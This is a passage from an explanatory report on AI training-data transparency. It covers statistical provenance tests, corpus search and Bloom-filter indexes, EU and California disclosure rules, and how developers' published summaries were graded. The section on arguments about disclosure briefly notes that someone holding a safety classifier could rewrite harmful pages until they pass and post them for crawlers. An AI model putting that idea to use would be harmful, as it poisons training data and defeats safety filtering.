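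The correlations are tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but the tester can use many examples. The strength of the evidence depends roughly on *ρ*√*n*, where *ρ* is the correlation and *n* is the number of examples. A correlation of 0.01 over 10,000 examples gives 1, which could easily happen by chance. The same correlation over a million examples gives 10, which would happen by chance about once in 10²³ tests.

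Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models that others had made by further training Pythia and OLMo models. The p-value was at most one in 100 million in all but six cases. Three of the Pythia derivatives that were hardest to identify had also become much worse at predicting ordinary text. The test can work on an online service that returns only text, because the tester can estimate the probabilities from its answers.

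Another version of the test works when the tester has only some text and cannot query the model that produced it. A few hundred tokens can be enough if the tester repeats the last part of the original training several times in different orders. Without that retraining, the test needs several hundred thousand tokens.

The original test also exposed an error in a public record. According to its documentation, one Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights was trained on the version of the Pile without duplicates, but its probabilities follow the order of the version with duplicates (p = 10⁻⁶⁰).

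If a test shows that a chatbot derives from an open model, outsiders learn that its training history includes that model's corpus, but not what the company added afterward. The tester needs the order of the open model's training data, which few developers publish. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that other developers could disclose the order for a subset of their data, such as Wikipedia articles.

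### Searching an open corpus

When the corpus is public, outsiders can search it for a text. Before their experiment, Banaei and colleagues searched 8.3 tebibytes of OLMo 2's training data for passages of 40 or more words that matched their supposedly new documents. They removed the 156 documents that had a match.

*OLMoTrace* (2025), a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, searches for long stretches of a model's answer that appear word for word in its training data. It favors the more distinctive stretches and displays the documents that contain them. A prebuilt index of the corpus lets it do this within seconds, even for trillions of tokens.

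A developer can also offer a limited search without releasing the corpus. In *Data Portraits* (2023), Marone and Van Durme propose a compact public index that uses a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at 0. The developer cuts the corpus into short snippets, uses several hash functions to turn each snippet into positions in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. An outsider can then look up a snippet by computing its positions and checking the bits there. If any bit is 0, the snippet is not in the index; otherwise, it probably is.

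When a lookup uses seven hash functions and half of the index's bits are set to 1, a snippet that is not in the corpus matches by chance with probability (1/2)⁷, or 0.8 percent. Two such snippets in a row both match about 0.006 percent of the time, so a long run of matches is convincing evidence that the text is in the corpus. At ten bits per 50-character snippet, the index takes up about 2.5 percent as much space as plain English text, and Marone and Van Durme report about 3 percent. Unlike a Merkle proof, a lookup does not require the developer to answer each query.

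A match in a corpus or a complete index shows that the words are in the data the developer published. It does not show that the model produced its answer because of that document, since the same phrase may occur in thousands of others. It also does not show that the document is accurate or that its author consented to its use. Shen and colleagues note that querying a model also cannot establish whether an author consented.

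A failed search, like a failed hash match, rules out only the exact wording. A lightly edited copy may still hold sensitive information (*Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*, 2026). A developer in a dispute can also omit or alter documents when it discloses its data (*On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, 2026). If the pool page is missing from the published corpus, its owner still can't tell whether the developer trained on it.

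## What must developers disclose about training data, and what do they disclose?

The owner of the invented pool page usually can't find out from outside whether a developer trained on it. The EU and California now require developers to publish a summary of their training data, but a summary wouldn't necessarily show whether that page was included.

### The EU summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training, even if they release the model under an open license. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form they must fill in. The form covers every stage of training, from pretraining to later tuning.

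The Act's preamble adds that the summary should be "generally comprehensive" instead of "technically detailed", partly to protect trade secrets. The Commission therefore requires more detail about public data than about data obtained through private deals.

| Source of the data | What the provider must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each large one, meaning more than 3 percent of the provider's public data of that type, and a general description of the rest |
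| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, video or audio |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Pages the provider crawled | The crawler's name and behavior, the collection dates, the kinds of site, and the top 10 percent of domain names by amount of content |
| User data | Whether the provider used any, and from which products |
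| AI-generated data | The models that produced it |

If the developer crawled the pool page itself, the site's name would appear only if the site supplied enough text to rank in the top 10 percent of domains. Smaller companies can list the top 5 percent of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The owner of an unlisted site can ask the developer, but the developer doesn't have to answer. If the page came from Common Crawl, the developer has to name only Common Crawl.

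Providers report the amount of text in one of three bands: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The middle band would include *Manacá-1B*'s 20 billion tokens and Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion. In a blog post, Maynard compared 11 summaries and found six in the top band and five in the middle one. Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were in the same band as an open model with 3 billion weights. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticizes the Commission for choosing broad ranges over the precise figures Open Future had proposed.

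The amounts also refer to the data after filtering, so they don't show how much the provider removed. A separate field covers removal, but only of content illegal under EU law, especially child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and unauthorized copies of protected works. The provider gives a "general description" of its measures, such as keywords or classifiers, but doesn't have to name a classifier, state a threshold or report how many documents it removed.

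Much of the text that safety filters target is legal. The biology papers that O'Brien and colleagues filtered out came from ordinary scientific literature, and most insults and profanity are lawful too. A provider that left all of this text in could still fill in the field correctly. The EU summary can therefore help a rightsholder or a privacy regulator more than someone who wants to know whether the data is safe.

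### Dates and enforcement

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these providers, gained the power to enforce the duty only on 2 August 2026. A provider that breaks the rules can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

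The AI Office can check whether a provider filled in the template correctly and can require it to make changes, but it will not check whether particular works are in the training data. It can require documents from a provider under Article 91 and, if those are insufficient, evaluate the model under Article 92.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some of the requests concerned safety and security. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary nor taken part in informal talks with the office.

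### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems available to the public since January 2022 to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. The law exempts some systems for security, aircraft and national defense. A January 2026 legal alert on Mondaq lists the 12 items that the summary must include, grouped here by subject.

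| Subject | Items |
|---|---|
| Origin | Sources or owners; whether the developer bought or licensed the data; when it collected the data; when it first used the data |
| Content | Number of data points; their types; any material under copyright, trademark or patent; personal information; aggregate consumer information; use of synthetic data |
| Use | How the datasets serve the system's purpose; any cleaning, processing or modification, and the reason for it |

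The last item is the only one that clearly covers safety filtering. It applies to more than illegal content, unlike the EU field, so a developer that removed biology papers would have to disclose that it modified the data and why. But the law doesn't specify how detailed a "high-level summary" must be. OpenAI and Anthropic both posted documents in response to the law, and neither named a specific dataset.

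The penalties are also much smaller than in the EU. Shen and colleagues point out that AB 2013 doesn't name an agency to enforce it. The state's attorney general could probably sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A private citizen would have to show a financial loss caused by the failure to disclose, and could win only restitution or a court order.

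xAI, the developer of Grok, sued the attorney general over the law. The company argues that the law forces it to give up trade secrets, in violation of the Fifth Amendment's protection of property, and compels speech, in violation of the First. In March 2026, a federal court in California refused to block enforcement. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, and was still appealing in late October, according to Orr's *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (2026).

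Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, compare the required summary to an ingredient label and say that courts have consistently rejected similar objections from other industries. They filed a brief against xAI, joined by 18 other organizations, so they are not neutral. They warn that if xAI wins on free speech grounds, companies will have a way to attack other state laws on AI transparency, including New York's RAISE Act.

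xAI has since published an EU summary covering Grok 4.5. That weakens its trade-secret argument for the items that the two laws share, although a company facing a large EU fine may publish things it would rather keep private.

### What developers have published

For months after the EU duty began, the leading developers published almost nothing in the required form. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and Google released Gemini 3 that November, each with a very brief description of its training data in the model card.

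Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for such summaries in January 2026 and found four, along with a Microsoft document in a similar format. They found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI.

The five documents were graded on 242 small checks drawn from the template. An answer earns 1 point if it is sufficient, 0.5 if partly sufficient and 0 if not, and more important checks count for more. The transparency score combines the checks on whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. The usefulness score depends on how easy the information is to find and understand.

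| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

Microsoft left out whole sections of its document on Phi-4's training data. In one field about public data, it wrote only that it follows the laws on personal information. But it had not labelled the document as the summary the law requires, and that summary isn't due until August 2027 because Phi-4 came out before August 2025.

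The paper says its overall scores are averages of the section scores, but the numbers don't match. For usefulness, SmolLM3's section scores average about 70 percent instead of the reported 86, and Bielik's average about 83 instead of 71, which would put Bielik ahead of SmolLM3. Apertus would still be first and Phi-4 last on both measures.

The grades also measure only the quality of the published documents, which the researchers did not compare with the training data. A false summary might therefore have earned an A if it was neatly completed. Bria AI could do well without disclosing much because it trained only on licensed data, about which the template requires very little.

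Many more summaries have appeared since then. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, tracks them. According to its *GPT-5.5* (2026), OpenAI had a summary for that model by late June and updated it on 29 July, four days before enforcement began. The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 in early August, and its *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 by 2 December, 64 of them graded. The table shows the lab's grades for one model from each of several developers.

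| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 | Swiss AI Initiative | B+ | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

The lab also lists 46 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, that it believes need a summary but for which it found none. It calls this list preliminary. One summary can legally cover several models, so some of the 46 may not need their own.

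In August, the lab reported that no provider had identified the specific websites it crawled, although the template requires a list of domains. Most providers named Common Crawl but not the snapshots they used. If providers disclosed the snapshot dates, the owner of the pool page could check whether Common Crawl had captured the page in time.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) has the same gaps. OpenAI names only one public dataset, Common Crawl, and gives no dates for it. It lists categories such as "legal and government resources" instead of domain names. The template has only "Yes" and "No" boxes for whether the provider licensed data from rightsholders, but OpenAI added a third box, "Other", and ticked it.

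OpenAI's answers about user data are easy to misread. It ticked "No" for training on users' interactions with Astra, presumably because nobody outside the company had used the model yet, but "Yes" for interactions with its other products. It explained that it may train on ChatGPT conversations, subject to privacy settings and opt-outs.

### How developers describe safety filtering

In its two-sentence entry on illegal content, OpenAI says it applies screening measures, which "may include" automated filtering, keyword rules, hash matching and classifiers. Elsewhere in the summary, it describes the data as filtered for "quality and safety". These statements don't show which methods OpenAI used for Astra or how many documents it removed.

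AI Accountability Lab found that Microsoft also wrote that it "may use" certain measures, and that the section on illegal content in xAI's summary for Grok did not mention removing child sexual abuse material. The table compares some of these statements with accounts from more open projects.

| Document | Scorer | Threshold | Amount removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra | General types only | Not given | Not given |
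| xAI's summary for Grok, as described by AI Accountability Lab | No relevant measures | Not given | Not given |
| *Apertus* | Toxicity classifiers for nine languages | Worst-scoring 5 percent in each language | 5 percent of the documents filtered |
| O'Brien and colleagues' paper | Word list, then ModernBERT-Large | Two listed terms, then a score of 0.0105 | About 5 percent of midtraining documents |

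The last two rows come from research reports, which have more room for detail than a legal form. But even a long technical report can contain little about safety filtering. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* describes quality filtering in detail. Reflection started with 245 billion web pages and had 97 billion documents left after removing exact copies. It then sorted these into mathematics, code, science, and other English and non-English text, and filtered each group separately. It found that standard web filters would have removed 80 to 88 percent of the tokens in the technical web text it selected.

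Reflection also gives a formula for comparing quality filters:

efficiency = (average quality after filtering − average quality before) / share of tokens removed

Suppose a filter removes 40 percent of the tokens and raises the average quality score from 1.5 to 2.1 on a scale of 0 to 4. Its efficiency is 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5. Removing tokens at random has an expected efficiency of zero. A developer could publish the same kind of calculation for a safety filter, using the share of harmful text before and after filtering. This would require only a few numbers and reveal no documents. Reflection's paragraph on safety filtering gives no threshold or document count.

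The threshold that Chen and colleagues published was for experimental models, so it doesn't establish how Anthropic filters the data for Claude.

### Arguments for and against disclosure

Companies treat the way they choose and clean data as a trade secret, and the legal alert on Mondaq compares it to a secret recipe. Such knowledge appears valuable, since Li and colleagues raised a model's score by more than five points just by changing the positive examples used to train a quality classifier. A competitor could also save a lot of work by copying a developer's mixing weights, but it would gain little from knowing that a safety filter removed 3 percent of the documents.

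Some disclosures could help people misuse the data or the filter. Anyone with a copy of a safety classifier can rewrite a harmful page until it passes, then post it for crawlers to collect. A list of removed pages can lead people to harmful material, which LAION had to consider when it cleaned LAION-5B. These are good reasons not to publish every classifier and page address, but a developer could still show them to a regulator in confidence.

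Disclosure can also provide evidence for a lawsuit. Shen and colleagues argue that a developer may rationally ignore AB 2013, because its penalties are small compared with what the developer could lose in a copyright or privacy case. This legal risk helps explain why the summaries are vague. It is a poor argument against the EU's requirement, since one of that law's stated purposes is to help people enforce their rights.

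Supporters of disclosure can point to LAION-5B, where outsiders found child sexual abuse images because its list of image links was public. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz argue that if small open-source teams can produce a good summary, rich companies can too. Rich companies can do the work, but the developers of Apertus, an open-source model, risked much less by naming their data because they had chosen data they had permission to use.

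### What a regulator could check

Shen and colleagues identify three common mistakes in data transparency laws. The first, which they call the specification gap, is requiring disclosures that don't serve the law's goal. For instance, people who want to know whether a model was trained on their personal information need to be able to search the data for it, but no current law requires developers to allow that. The same gap affects safety, because a description of general measures can't show how much dangerous text remains in the data.

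The enforcement gap is the difference between requiring accurate disclosures and making sure companies provide them. Shen and colleagues use U.S. food labels as a warning. In 1994, random tests by the Food and Drug Administration found that 48 percent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Regulators later stopped random testing, and from 1998 to 2008 the agency won only two court orders over misleading labels.

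The third mistake, the impact gap, is assuming that accurate information will change what companies do or what the public understands. Shen and colleagues base this point mainly on research into other kinds of mandatory disclosure. The AI laws are too new to tell whether the same thing will happen with them.

How much a regulator can verify depends on what the developer hands over.

| What the developer provides | What a regulator could check | What remains uncertain |
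|---|---|---|
| General description | Whether every field has an answer, and whether the answers agree | Whether the answers are true |
| List of crawled domains | Whether those sites' logs show visits from the named crawler | Which pages the developer kept |
| Filtering code, classifier and threshold | How the filter treats test documents | Whether the developer ran it on the whole corpus |
| Yes-or-no answers about single documents | Whether the developer admits using a document known to be in the data | Whether a "no" is true |
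| Random sample of the corpus | Roughly what share of documents the classifier flags | Very rare harms, and whether the sample was really random |
| Whole corpus | The score of every document | Whether the developer also trained on something else |

AB 2013 requires only a general description, and the EU template adds the list of domains. The other rows would require access that neither summary provides, though the AI Office might obtain some of it by requesting documents. Shen and colleagues expect regulators will often have to rely on complaints from people, such as data workers or suppliers, who know a disclosure is wrong. A developer could use cryptographic proofs to support some claims without handing over the data, but these proofs are still too slow for a full pretraining run.

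Even a general description can raise questions that a regulator could put to the developer. In its summary for Astra, OpenAI names GPTBot as its crawler and gives the collection period as approximately March 2013 to May 2026, but OpenAI was not founded until December 2015. Either someone else crawled some of the material earlier, or the dates refer to something other than collection.

Orr objects that even a complete list of contents would not explain why a developer included or excluded anything. For example, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run web crawlers, but outsiders don't know how the crawlers select pages. Research on other crawlers suggests that page selection can favor older, well-linked sites in English. Orr adds that developers often write their documentation afterward, turning a series of improvised decisions into a tidy account.

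Apertus's developers exempted two collections of educational web pages from their toxicity filter. A list of datasets would include the collections but not the exemption. The developers also published their reasoning, so readers can judge which kinds of harm it covers.

A regulator can rescore a sample of documents much more easily than it can check a developer's motives for choosing a threshold, and a company can invent a good reason later. A dated log of the thresholds a team tried and rejected, kept during the work, would be harder to alter afterwards.
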